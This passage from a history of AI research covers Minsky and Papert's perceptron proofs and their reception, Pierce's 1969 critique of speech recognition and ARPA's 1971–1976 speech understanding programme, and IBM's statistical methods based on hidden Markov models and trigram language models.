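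A machine with tests of every size can compute parity, but its weights become enormous. Suppose the total must be at least 1 for "yes" and at most 0 for "no". Each extra lit point must then move the total by at least 1, alternately up and down. Successive moves therefore differ by at least 2, successive differences between those moves differ by at least 4, and so on, doubling each time. The weight bⱼ, which applies to tests of j points, is the result of taking such differences j times, so its size is at least 2ʲ⁻¹. For 20 points the largest weight is at least 524,288. For the 400 sensors of the Mark I, it would have at least 121 digits.

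The Mark I stored each weight as the position of a motor-driven electrical dial. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) argued that once a picture has more than about 20 points, no simple device of this kind could store the full range of weights that some patterns need. For some patterns, the weights grew faster than exponentially with the number of points, and storing them could take more memory than storing every figure that fits the pattern.

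Learning slows down for the same reason. Suppose all weights start at zero and each correction changes a weight by 1. A perceptron learning the parity of 20 points must then misclassify the picture with all 20 points lit at least 524,288 times, because no other picture changes the weight on the test that covers all of them. Minsky and Papert therefore thought it "vacuous" to cite the theorem that learning eventually succeeds. Trying every possible setting of the weights also succeeds eventually, and they wanted to know how much faster the learning procedure was.

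The result on connectedness attracted more attention because people care whether a figure in a picture is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert proved two versions. In the simpler one, each test covers only points within a circle of fixed diameter.

Their proof uses four figures. Each can be drawn as three long parallel bars, with a short upright at each end joining the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom bar. If both uprights go to the top bar, the bottom bar is loose and the figure is in two pieces. Moving only one upright, left or right, to the bottom bar makes the figure one piece. Moving both leaves the top bar loose, and the figure is in two pieces again.

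The bars are much longer than the circles, so no test covers both ends. Moving the left upright changes the perceptron's total by a, and moving the right one changes it by b. The total starts at or below the threshold, and either move alone must take it above, so a and b are both positive. Moving both adds a + b, which takes the total further above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. These are the exclusive-or conditions again, with the two ends of the figure in place of the two inputs.

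In the stronger version, each test can cover up to k points anywhere in the picture. Suppose that alternate rows of a grid are solid and the rows between them are empty except for a few scattered points. The figure is connected only if each row between solid rows contains at least one point to bridge the gap. A perceptron that recognised connectedness could therefore determine whether every one of m boxes contains a point. By counting how often a polynomial changes sign, Minsky and Papert proved that this requires tests of at least m points if each box is large enough. Larger pictures have room for more boxes, so no fixed k is enough. On a 100-by-100 grid with its opposite edges joined, the tests would have to cover many hundreds of points each.

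A small conventional program can do the same job step by step, tracing its way around the figure and remembering only two positions. This contrast interested Minsky and Papert more than Rosenblatt's machines did, because they wanted a general theory of which problems computers can split into parts and work on simultaneously. People are not good at judging connectedness at a glance either. The book's 1972 cover shows a swirling figure that a reader has to trace from end to end. James Anderson, a cognitive scientist at Brown University, concluded that the limits of perceptrons resemble those of people, so such networks may be poor engineering devices but "great models for mental function".

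### The judgement about more layers

These theorems are correct, but they apply only to machines with one layer of adjustable weights and a restriction on what each test may cover. Adding another layer of threshold units makes it possible to compute exclusive-or. One hidden unit outputs 1 if x₁ − x₂ > 0, the other outputs 1 if x₂ − x₁ > 0, and the output unit outputs 1 if either of them does.

| x₁ | x₂ | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
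|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no | yes |
| 0 | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no | no | no |

Minsky and Papert had published exclusive-or in this form in 1967, as two threshold units joined by "or". The same paper contains a method for computing parity. For each number k up to N, it uses a unit that outputs 1 if at least k points are lit. The units have alternating weights of +1 and −1, so their total is 1 when the number of lit points is odd and 0 when it is even. Each unit covers the whole picture, which the limit on order rules out. But 400 of these units, with weights no larger than 1, can compute a parity that would otherwise need weights of 121 digits.

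So two layers could represent the solution, and the unsolved problem was how to train them. Rosenblatt's procedure corrects the weights of a unit that has given a wrong answer. In a two-layer network, the right answer is known only for the output unit. If the output is wrong, the procedure cannot identify which hidden unit was at fault or what it should have answered. Rosenblatt had described many of the difficulties of training several layers in the early 1960s, in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, and he regarded them as work still to be done.

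Minsky and Papert discussed multilayer networks in their last chapter. They had studied machines with two layers of threshold units, which they called Gamba perceptrons, but had found no other interesting class of multilayer machine whose principles had much to do with the perceptron's. They observed that networks with loops raise all the questions of the general theory of computing machines, and that networks without loops can compute only properties of finite order if the order is limited at each layer. Without such a limit, they wrote, "the monster of vacuous generality" returns, because threshold units can be combined to build any computer.

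In the passage that people remember, Minsky and Papert said the perceptron had attractive features, including its linearity, its learning theorem and its simplicity, but they saw no reason to expect a machine with many layers to share them. They nevertheless considered it "an important research problem to elucidate (or reject)" their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile".

Minsky and Papert labelled this a conjecture. Their second observation has a proof. If each unit receives at most k inputs and the network has L layers, no unit can depend on more than kᴸ points. But this limit holds only while the number of layers stays fixed. Exclusive-or networks that combine inputs two at a time can compute the parity of 400 points in nine rounds. Minsky and Papert had no theorem showing that training was impossible, and no failed experiment. They were right that nobody had a learning theorem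 for several layers to match Rosenblatt's, but that is weak evidence that training would not work.

In the last chapter, Minsky and Papert asked whether someone could just build a perceptron and see if it recognised connected figures, and answered "No." In the introduction they explained that they saw no good in experiments that ignored limits which would appear as soon as a small model was scaled up. This is a sensible objection to a demonstration with two or three shapes, but applied to multilayer networks, it would have left the "important research problem" to people who could prove theorems about them.

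### Whether the book ended the field

Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks in general could not work, and its tone encouraged this reading. In the introduction, Minsky and Papert dismissed most of the writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value", usually without naming the work they criticised. They wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had obtained "generally disappointing" results, because their machines worked on very simple problems and got rapidly worse on harder ones. They said they had both felt a "somewhat therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a misconception about machines that work as a whole rather than through their parts. They also insisted that they were not opposed to machines that learn. In their view, fast learning required a good deal of built-in structure, and a perceptron with tests designed for a suitable task could learn well.

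Specialists noticed the gap between the theorems and the conclusion people drew from them. H. D. Block, reviewing the book in 1970, praised its "mathematical virtuosity" but pointed out that it dealt with "a severely limited class of machines". *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017), a blog post based on a seminar talk, similarly objects that Minsky and Papert used the word "perceptron" for a much simplified version of what researchers at the time meant by it.

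In 1989 the sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for his thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991). They included Minsky, Marshall Yovits, who had managed the Navy's grant to Rosenblatt, and Charles Rosen, who had led work on neural networks at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). They described a bitter quarrel between Minsky and Rosenblatt. The two had been at the same high school in the Bronx, and their arguments at conferences drew an audience. Rosen thought that Minsky was upset to see a newcomer win fame in a field Minsky had abandoned. Yovits complained that people at MIT had disparaged both Rosenblatt's work and the Navy for paying for it.

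Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 the machines "didn't seem to be going anywhere", although researchers were trying to get money for bigger ones. He said that he and Papert then set out to work out what was possible. He remembered "maybe thousands of projects" in the early 1960s, far more than the hundred or so groups in the book.

In the usual story, Minsky and Papert proved that progress with neural networks was impossible, so researchers abandoned them. Olazaran (1996) calls this the "official history" in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, and argues that it took hold because symbolic AI was establishing itself as the legitimate form of the field, with its own funding sources and authorities. The researchers closest to the problem read the proofs in several ways, and the proofs alone did not settle which reading would be accepted.

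The funding history supports part of this account. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was the main patron of symbolic AI. According to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, Olazaran's source for the claim that ARPA supported symbolic work on a larger scale than the Navy supported Rosenblatt was Marvin Denicoff, who directed information sciences at the Office of Naval Research. Minsky and Papert's 1967 paper, part of the mathematical case against perceptrons, acknowledged ARPA sponsorship through contracts with the Office of Naval Research, which was also involved in funding the perceptron.

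The order of events is the strongest evidence against the official history. Jack Cowan, another neural network researcher, recalled that work was already slowing by 1962 and that Minsky and Papert's criticisms were only part of the reason. Bernard Widrow, whose group at Stanford had built its own learning networks, maintained that by 1969 research on networks with several layers had overcome many of the limits described in the book. In 1966, Rosen's group at SRI had given up its Minos network for Shakey, a mobile robot controlled by symbolic programs. Olazaran (1993) describes separately how the controversy ended for Widrow's group, for SRI and for Rosenblatt, who died in a boating accident in 1971. Some work continued after that, mostly outside AI and more in Europe than in the United States.

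The book still did harm. Its arguments circulated in manuscript long before 1969, so they may have helped discourage researchers who left the field before then. It also gave people outside the field a reason to stay away, and by the 1970s many were citing it as a refutation of networks with several layers, though it contained no such refutation.

Olazaran's approach has its own weakness. He assumes that one side's technical superiority is a result of how a controversy ends and so cannot explain the outcome. That rules out in advance a simple explanation for some of the departures, which is that the machines were not improving and nobody knew how to train a second layer. Olazaran himself reports that the perceptron in the 1958 demonstration compared shapes only by how much they overlapped. It could tell a square on the left from a square on the right, but could not have separated squares from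 triangles of similar size scattered over both sides.

In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) used a version of Snow White to answer the charge that he and Minsky had tried to kill connectionism. Two sister sciences, one building models from artificial neurons and the other from programs, lived happily until "Lord DARPA" arrived with his money. The sister who used programs grew jealous and sent Minsky and Papert to bring back the other's heart. They brought back a pig's heart instead, because their theorems concerned only a simple kind of network.

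Papert admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that he believed misleading attempts at practical applications were wasting money and effort. He denied that this was the main motive. More than half of the book, he wrote, reported surprising things that perceptrons *can* do, and he blamed its reception on a habit in AI of judging each mechanism as good or bad for everything. The results on convexity support him. But readers who had met the phrases "sterile" and "without scientific value" in the same book had some excuse for missing the encouraging half.

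Papert still thought that people were exaggerating the power of the new networks. By then researchers could train hidden units with back-propagation, and one of their networks had learned exclusive-or after 2,232 rounds of training on the four possible inputs. He wondered whether to admire the learning or its slowness. He also rejected the idea that better computers had revived the field, since the influential demonstrations all ran on small machines and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". If he was right, researchers could have tested the "sterile" judgement within a year of the book's publication.

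## Pierce's attack on speech recognition and the ARPA programme, 1969–1976

Three years after the ALPAC report, the committee's chairman, John Pierce, criticised speech recognition in a three-page letter of his own, "Whither Speech Recognition?" (1969), in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. His employer, Bell Telephone Laboratories, had built the digit recogniser of 1952.

### The letter

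Pierce began by comparing the appeal of speech recognition to funders with that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. Liberman quotes the passage at length in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech group. Pierce wrote that nobody wins thoughtless funding with a plan to make soap 10 per cent cheaper, and added, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." He thought the glamour blinded researchers as much as it did their sponsors.

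His second charge was that researchers used poor methods. The typical researcher, he wrote, behaved like a mad inventor or an untrustworthy engineer, convinced by inspiration or untested rules that he could solve the whole problem. He would build an elaborate system that did very little or failed for unclear reasons. Pierce called such work "an experience, not an experiment", because the next researcher learned nothing from it.

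Pierce also made the theoretical argument that people understand speech by knowing roughly what a conversation is about and guessing the rest, rather than by recognising each sound or even each word. He quoted the psychologist William James in support. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015), a Japanese retrospective that borrows Pierce's title, repeats one of his examples, in which native speakers of English on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot. Pierce concluded that a general "phonetic typewriter", which would type whatever anyone said, was impossible unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English.

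Pierce also considered the narrower question of whether limited uses of voice control could pay for themselves. He put the best results at about 95 per cent correct for small vocabularies and a few speakers, and saw no economic use for such a machine.

Pierce's theoretical argument resembles Bar-Hillel's about the box in the pen and has a similar gap. People use their knowledge when they listen, as later experiments for ARPA confirmed, but it does not follow that a machine needs all of that knowledge. Denes and Fry's small table of sound sequences had already helped a machine in 1959, and ten years later nobody knew how much a larger one would help.

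### Bell Laboratories and the Stanford reply

Sadaoki Furui joined the research laboratories of NTT, the Japanese telephone company, in 1970. He writes that Pierce's letter led to a judgement that speech recognition research was pointless, which stopped work on it at Bell Laboratories. The work resumed several years later, when NTT sent the researcher Itakura to Bell. Furui does not date the restart, but his account implies the early or middle 1970s, since Pierce's letter appeared in 1969.

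The halt came quickly. In a draft reply dated 29 November 1969, Pierce's opponents already accused him of having killed off Bell's speech recognition work. The draft is a computer file in the directory of John McCarthy, a founder of symbolic AI who ran Stanford's artificial intelligence project. It is addressed to the same journal, and its writers call themselves "we" without giving names. They never finished it. They left dots in place of Pierce's job title and the full name of his translation committee, and a list of "sociological remarks" stops after the first. No published version has come to light, so the draft is evidence of what Pierce's opponents were thinking, but it had no known effect on the dispute.

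They declined to answer the charge of deceit because Pierce had offered no arguments for it. Pierce had also argued that keyboards and punched cards already worked well, and compared talking to a computer with steering a car by reins and shouts of "gee" and "haw". They replied that most people talk four to ten times as fast as they type.

On the phonetic typewriter they conceded a good deal. They agreed that speakers often leave out sounds, and that turning speech into standard written English often requires understanding it. They had four answers:

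- Nobody yet knew how much English a machine could transcribe from sounds and grammar alone.
- A rough transcript of the sounds might still be readable, or useful to another program.
- A program that takes spoken commands can know which commands make sense at that moment, just as a human listener would.
- Other researchers were working on meaning, though even more slowly, and speech researchers could use their results when they were ready.

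The third answer was the most practical, and ARPA's programme later depended on it.

The Stanford writers answered Pierce's remark about mad inventors by asserting that most researchers were seriously learning about speech, though they admitted they had made no survey. They came close to admitting his second charge, granting that results were often obscure, that this was often the experimenter's fault, and that nobody had settled what made a good experiment in computer science, which was still new.

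They also made a forecast, far more careful than Dostert's in 1954. In 1969 a PDP-10 computer could recognise a vocabulary of 100 words in real time with 95 per cent accuracy, which they called "not good enough". They thought economically useful results might be possible in limited settings, such as giving commands to a shared computer, with machines ten times as powerful, a screen showing users what the computer had recognised, and a few years' work on the programs.

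In the one sociological remark they completed, they accused Pierce of being disingenuous. He had presented his letter as an appeal to researchers, but they believed he was writing for the researchers' funders. They also called ALPAC's report a "hatchet job". They had funding to lose, since ARPA was already paying for speech research in McCarthy's project. Vicens (1969), *Aspects of Speech Recognition by Computer*, a doctoral thesis completed there that April, names ARPA as sponsor.

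Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report. He says that most American companies and academic researchers outside IBM spent the next decade either working on small vocabularies of isolated words or avoiding the field. His account fits what happened at Bell but leaves out ARPA, which began funding much more ambitious work two years after the letter.

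### What ARPA asked for in 1971

Science Applications Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975) records a talk to government sponsors by Bill Woods, who led the speech work at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company in Massachusetts. Woods said the programme began when ARPA asked a group of specialists whether anyone could build, in three years, a machine that understood a vocabulary of 10,000 words in real time, from any number of speakers, with noise in the background. After a couple of days they said no, but that there was a good chance of success with five years and more reasonable objectives.

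Reddy lists the group's unusually specific objectives in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. The system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, an artificial grammar and a single subject. It had to make fewer than 10 per cent semantic errors and use about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. A semantic error is a sentence whose meaning the machine gets wrong, so mistaking "a" for "the" usually doesn't count as one, though it would add to the word error rate. The budget was $15 million, according to *Speech Recognition*, a set of lecture slides on the field's history.

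The programme took "speech understanding" as its name and its aim, and its researchers accepted Pierce's premise that sound alone is not enough to recognise speech. Early on, they tested this with people who could read spectrograms, which are pictures of the energy in speech at each frequency over time. The readers looked at a small piece of the picture at a time, without the help of grammar or meaning, and got about a quarter of the sounds wrong even though they could list several possibilities when unsure. In a second experiment, a computer searched the vocabulary for words that fitted their partial descriptions, and the readers chose the ones that made sense. They identified 96 per cent of the words, and almost all the remaining mistakes were confusions of "a" and "the".

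Pierce had concluded from facts like these that engineers should give up on general speech recognition. ARPA's researchers concluded instead that a machine needed knowledge of grammar and subject matter, and that limiting the subject would reduce this knowledge to an amount they could program.

Arthur Samuel of Stanford disagreed with both conclusions. In *The Case for the Voice Typewriter* (1973), he argued that understanding speech is much harder than transcribing it, so it might be wise to reconsider the whole direction of current work.

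The main contractors were BBN, Carnegie Mellon University, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation (SDC) and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Haskins Laboratories, the Speech Communications Research Laboratory, Univac and the University of California at Berkeley did specialist research on speech sounds. Expectations rose again once funding arrived. In *The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication*, a RAND Corporation report for the agency, Turn (1974) forecast that the research should make spoken communication with computers technically and economically feasible "in a few years".

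### How the systems differed

All the contractors had to deal with ambiguity in speech. A stretch of sound might be any of several vowels, or two short sounds instead of one long one, so many words could fit each part of a sentence. The program had to find a sequence of these words that made a permissible sentence. The systems differed in how they stored knowledge of the language and in how many candidate sentences they kept under consideration.

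Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon built several systems in turn and treated the early ones as disposable. Hearsay-I, which they demonstrated in June 1972, recognised spoken chess moves. It had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, and the meaning module rejected moves that made no sense on the current board. Adding that module raised the share of sentences recognised correctly from 52 per cent to as much as 80 per cent.

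Hearsay-II kept the separate modules and let them cooperate more freely through a shared store called a blackboard. One module might post a guess that a certain syllable occurred at a certain moment. A second might then propose words containing that syllable, and a third might predict which words could come next. The modules did not have to run in a fixed order. By late 1975 the system had 15 sources of knowledge, and its task was to retrieve news in answer to questions such as "Is there any news about Democrats". The design made it easy to add or remove a module, but it also made processing a sentence slow.

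James Baker, a graduate student, took a different approach with Dragon, first demonstrated in April 1974. He put all the system's knowledge into one network before it processed any speech. Each path through the network was one way of pronouncing one permissible sentence. Dragon measured how well each path matched the sound using a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a sequence produced by states that are not observed directly. It followed all the paths in parallel and chose the best one overall, so it took five to ten times as long to run as Hearsay-I.

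Bruce Lowerre's Harpy, on which Reddy collaborated, combined ideas from both. It kept Dragon's single network but dropped the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and it compared each short segment of speech with stored templates of sounds. At each step it discarded every path that scored much worse than the current best, a technique called beam search. If the best path after half a second led to "give me" and another, scoring almost as well, led to "get me", Harpy kept both but dropped a third path leading to "who wrote" because it fit the sound badly. Discarding paths greatly reduced the computation, but Harpy never went back to reconsider them, so a mumbled first word could make it lose the right sentence permanently.

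BBN's system was called SPEECHLIS in 1975 and finally HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean". Its designers wanted it to handle freer language than a network of fixed sentences can easily represent. Woods told the 1975 meeting that in the simplest languages, one word limits the next to three or four choices, and a diagram can show every possible sentence. When speakers can insert any name from a long list, or combine phrases by general rules, he said, the machine may have to choose among a hundred or two hundred words by sound alone. BBN therefore used a rule-based grammar and a semantic network, which records how concepts relate to one another.

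### The results of 1976

Harpy met the targets. The table compares the 1971 objectives with its performance, as Reddy reported it.

| | Target, 1971 | Harpy, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Subject | One constrained task | Document retrieval |
| Semantic errors | Under 10% | 5% |
| Instructions per second of speech | About 300 million | About a tenth of that |

The machine's word error rate was 3 per cent. The steering committee's summary, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), reports 91 per cent sentence accuracy for five speakers. This is consistent with a semantic error rate of 5 per cent, because the machine could get a word wrong and still respond correctly.

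According to the lecture slides, Harpy ran at 80 times real time, taking four minutes to process a three-second sentence. This still met the target of "a few times real time", because the study group had defined that speed for a computer that could carry out 100 million instructions a second, on which Harpy would have kept up with the speaker. The PDP-10 it ran on was far slower. Ten times more computing power, the Stanford writers' condition in 1969, would still have left Harpy eight times too slow for conversation at this vocabulary size, although Reddy reported that a multiprocessor version already ran faster than real time on several smaller tasks.

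The slides give the other systems' scores as 74 per cent for Hearsay-II, 44 per cent for BBN and 24 per cent for SDC. These scores are a poor basis for ranking the systems. Hearsay-II's 74 per cent matches its result on a more complex grammar than Harpy's. On Harpy's grammar, Hearsay-II's semantic error was 16 per cent, and even that figure came from about 100 sentences out of its training data. The contractors had also chosen different subjects, and SDC and SRI had worked on questions about a database of 265 American, Soviet and British warships.

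A system's accuracy on its training sentences could greatly overstate how well it handled new ones. In late 1975 Reddy reported preliminary trials in which Harpy recognised 80 to 100 per cent of its training sentences but only 25 to 48 per cent of the test sentences. The trials used a language for giving programming instructions in which almost any word could follow any other.

Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group through the programme's last years, was scathing about the official verdict in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the text of a 2009 lecture. IBM had attended ARPA's meetings but did not compete. Jelinek recalled that the sponsors declared the project a success because it "met its goals", and objected that the goals were easy. The participants had measured the difficulty of a grammar by its branching factor, the average number of words that could come next, which he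 called a false measure.

Suppose, for example, that every sentence has ten words, with 100 choices for the first word and only one for each of the others. This grammar allows only 100 sentences, but the average number of choices is (100 + 9)/10, or 10.9, which makes it look fairly hard. A language with p equally likely choices for each word has p¹⁰ ten-word sentences, so it would have 100 if p were about 1.6. Jelinek's group called this number perplexity. Jelinek put it at about 7 for IBM's own test grammar and 2 for ARPA's.

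His general point is right, but his figure for ARPA is doubtful. He attributed it to a grammar called Resource Management, but according to the lecture slides that task dates from 1985, nine years after the programme ended. Reddy had also used the better measure. In November 1975 he showed a table of the equivalent number of choices in each language, calculated from its entropy, as perplexity is. The figures were 7.3 for Carnegie Mellon's chess task, 7.2 for a Lincoln Laboratory task and 7.3 for IBM's grammar. On that evidence ARPA's earlier tasks were about as hard as IBM's. The table does not cover the 1,011-word task on which Harpy met its target.

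Jelinek also maintained that Dragon was "clearly the best" of the systems. The measurements do not support that if he meant accuracy. In November 1975 Dragon got 31 per cent of sentences right on a 194-word vocabulary at 122 times real time, while Harpy had reached 88 per cent at 24 times real time. Reddy gives no result for Dragon on the 1,011-word task. Jelinek had a better case if he meant that Dragon's approach was the most promising, since hidden Markov models later became standard. But he was hardly neutral, because IBM used the same method and had hired Baker and his wife Janet, who worked on Dragon with him, before they received their doctorates.

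Reddy, whose laboratory had built the winning system, called the programme one of the few five-year predictions in AI that came true on time and within budget. He had an interest in saying so, but the targets were public, numerical and set five years earlier, so he could not have adjusted them to suit the result. Harpy's success therefore counts against Pierce's charge of deceit and his view that such research produced no clear knowledge. It does not count against his claim about the general typewriter, because nobody had tried to build one.

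### How the programme ended

Many histories of AI give a different account of how the programme ended. According to them, ARPA had expected a machine that would obey a pilot's spoken commands, felt cheated when Carnegie Mellon's could follow only sentences with the words in a particular order, and in 1974 cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year.

The documents of the time contradict this. BBN's first contract did end at about that point, after four years and with a five-volume final report, but the company was in the middle of a five-year speech programme and continued the work under a new contract. Woods (1975), in *Speech Understanding Systems*, covers a full year of that contract from 30 October 1974, and BBN's *Speech Understanding Systems* (1976) continues the series to the end of January 1976. System Development Corporation (1974) reported on its work up to September of that year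 and set out plans for further work. In November 1975 Reddy was still describing Carnegie Mellon's new systems to the programme's manager, David Carlstrom, and expected them to be working by November 1976.

The story may be a garbled memory of a reorganisation. SRI and SDC started on separate systems and then joined forces, and by 1975 Woods counted only three teams building complete systems: Carnegie Mellon, BBN, and SDC with SRI. The $3 million also looks wrong for a single university, because $15 million over five years comes to $3 million a year for the entire programme. As for the fixed order of words, the 1971 study group had asked for an artificial grammar from the start.

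The programme lacked a successor. Carlstrom opened the November 1975 meeting by saying that funding was reaching "a very strained point". He said the programme would end in another year and ARPA would probably find it hard to keep paying at the same level. He asked the other agencies at the meeting what they planned to spend.

Their answers were not encouraging. Bruno Beek of the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center complained that outsiders could not tell how many speakers ARPA's systems would have to handle, how much tuning each one needed, or whether the results applied to their own problems. An Army representative had found that the Defense Department's document centre had received almost none of the progress reports from the first three years. Another official had money for nuclear security, but only for a direct application.

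The contractors could not always answer such questions. M. I. Bernstein of SDC admitted that they did not yet know how to characterise the parts of a system, let alone the whole. Carlstrom's predecessor, J. C. R. Licklider, had told him a year earlier to develop better measurements, but Carlstrom conceded that ARPA had also pushed the teams to choose subjects of military interest, which cost money and contributed little to the research. According to the minutes by Science Applications Inc., one participant argued for a follow-on programme just to analyse what the contractors had built, comparing their systems to moon rocks that somebody now had to examine. Pierce had complained six years earlier that nobody could learn from a failed system, and the researchers were now having some of the same trouble learning from systems that worked.

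After the Speech Understanding Research (SUR) programme, ARPA did not start another speech recognition programme until the mid-1980s. The proceedings of a December 1977 meeting, NASA's *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (1977), refer to "the termination of the ARPA SUR Program". Mike Curran of the Naval Air Development Center told the meeting that total government and industry spending on voice technology was nevertheless rising. More companies were selling recognisers for specific markets, and the money was moving from basic research to engineering. This was roughly the limited commercial use that the Stanford writers had forecast and Pierce had doubted.

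## Statistical speech recognition and the return of government funding, 1972–1995

### Why IBM started when others stopped

IBM set up a group to work on continuous speech in early 1972, little more than two years after Pierce's letter had driven most American laboratories out of the field or into small problems. According to Jelinek, the group came about because some people at IBM worried that computers would soon be so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones. Somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a great deal of computing power, and a task force studied the idea in 1971 and recommended a research group. Because IBM was looking for ways to keep computers busy, Pierce's argument that a recogniser would not pay for itself gave it little reason to stay out.

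Jelinek came to the work by accident. He taught at Cornell and had forgotten to arrange anything for the summer of 1972, so he phoned an IBM manager he knew from a sabbatical. The manager soon left for another post, and when IBM failed to recruit an MIT professor to replace him, Jelinek got the job within weeks. Only four members of the group knew anything about speech. Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had written their doctoral theses on information theory, the statistical theory of communication that Weaver had recommended to translators in 1949.

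By 1972 hardly anyone was applying that theory to language. Liberman traces the change to a 1957 book by Noam Chomsky, who went on to dominate linguistics. Chomsky observed that nobody had ever said "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", or the same words in reverse order. He argued that any statistical model would therefore treat the two as equally remote from English, although only the first is grammatical. Liberman says later research disproved this as a general objection to statistical models, but it convinced many people at the time. A student at MIT in the late 1970s quoted one of his artificial intelligence professors as saying, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake."

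### The noisy channel

IBM's group treated speech recognition as a communication problem. The speaker's words pass through a channel, where noise and variation alter them, and come out as sound. The machine has to infer the original words from that sound.

Let A be the recorded sound and W a possible sequence of words. The machine should choose the W with the highest P(W|A), the probability of those words given that sound. Nobody can estimate this directly by counting, because hardly any recording ever occurs twice. But there are two ways to write the probability that the words and the sound occur together, and they must be equal:

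P(W|A) × P(A) = P(A|W) × P(W)

Dividing both sides by P(A) gives

P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate W because the sound does not change, so the machine can ignore P(A) and choose the W that makes P(A|W) × P(W) largest.

The IBM group's acoustic model estimated P(A|W), the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and its language model estimated P(W), the probability that anyone would say those words at all. The group could build the two models separately, and the language model needed only text, which was much easier to collect than recordings.

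For example, many Americans pronounce "wrote a" and "rode a" almost identically. Suppose someone says one of the two sentences in the table to a machine, and the sound fits "rode" slightly better. All the numbers are invented.

| Sentence | Acoustic model | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wrote a letter | 5 in a million | 2 in 10 million | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| He rode a letter | 6 in a million | 1 in 10 billion | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

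The product for "wrote" is about 1,700 times as large, so the machine prints "He wrote a letter". If the last word had been "horse", the language model would have given "rode" the higher probability. Pierce had argued that people recognise speech by knowing roughly what to expect. This method gives a machine some of the same help, although the machine does not understand what a letter or a horse is.

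### Hidden Markov models

The acoustic model has to account for the way sounds run together. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* (Makhoul and Schwartz, 1994) illustrates this with the phrase "grey whales". The recording shows no gap between the two words and no clear point where one sound stops and the next begins. Both words contain the same vowel, but it looks different in each because the speaker's mouth is still moving from the previous sound and already moving towards the next.

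The IBM group, like James Baker with his Dragon system at Carnegie Mellon, used hidden Markov models. A Markov chain consists of states, with a probability for each move from one state to another. If each state produces its own symbol, an observer can work out the states from the symbols. In a hidden Markov model, each state can produce any symbol, with its own probability for each one, so an observer can only estimate which states produced the symbols.

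In the version that Makhoul and Schwartz describe, a program measures the spectrum of the speech 100 times a second and replaces each measurement with a symbol, which is the number of the closest of 256 stored spectra. Each speech sound has a model with three states, which correspond roughly to its beginning, middle and end. At every step the model stays in the same state or moves forward. It can represent a drawn-out sound by staying in a state longer and a clipped one by skipping the middle state.

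The probability of a path through the model is the product of the probabilities of its moves and of the symbols its states produce. Suppose three successive measurements come from the beginning, middle and end states, which produce the observed symbols with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and each move between states has a probability of 0.5. The path then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.0015.

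To represent a word, the program joins the models of its sounds in the order given by a pronunciation dictionary, and it joins words to make sentences. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the speech, but the Viterbi algorithm avoids trying them all. When two paths reach the same state at the same moment, everything that can happen afterwards has the same probability for both. The less probable path can therefore never become the more probable one, and the program drops it. Unlike Harpy's beam search, which could discard the right answer, this step never discards the most probable path.

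The probabilities come from a training procedure that Baum and his colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre for the US government, developed in the late 1960s. It starts with rough guesses, uses them to estimate which states probably produced each part of the training recordings, then recalculates the probabilities from those estimates. About five rounds are usually enough. The procedure needs only the recordings, a transcript and the pronunciation dictionary, so nobody has to mark where each sound begins. Most systems in ARPA's 1970s programme relied on stored templates and hand-written rules, which took far more human labour to improve.

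### Counting words in threes

The IBM group's first task used sentences generated by an artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." The group had written the grammar, so it knew the exact probability of every sentence. In about 1978 it turned to real English, where nobody knew these probabilities. Stan Petrick, a linguist lent to the group, had promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did, and the phrase became a standing joke.

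John Cocke, a computer designer who had served on the 1971 task force, suggested using trigrams, or sequences of three words. A trigram model assumes that each word depends only on the two before it. The probability of "He wrote a letter" is then approximately

P(he, wrote) × P(a | he, wrote) × P(letter | wrote, a)

A program estimates the last factor as the fraction of occurrences of "wrote a" in a large body of text that are followed by "letter". If "wrote a" occurs 200 times and "wrote a letter" 50 times, the estimate is 0.25.

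People constantly use word sequences that the training text does not contain. If the text never includes "rode a camel", the estimate for "camel" after "rode a" is zero. The whole sentence then has a probability of zero, so the machine must get it wrong however clearly someone says it. More text helps only a little. The 1989 *White Paper on Spoken Language Systems*, by Makhoul, Jelinek and colleagues, described the best dictation model of the time. Its counts came from 250 million words of text, but a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion trigrams. Even if no trigram had occurred twice, the text could have contained only one in 32,000 of them.

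The IBM group dealt with this by smoothing, which means moving some probability from sequences that occurred to sequences that did not. Its first method was linear interpolation, a weighted average of three estimates. For a word w after the words u and v, it is

P(w | u, v) = λ₃ f(w | u, v) + λ₂ f(w | v) + λ₁ f(w)

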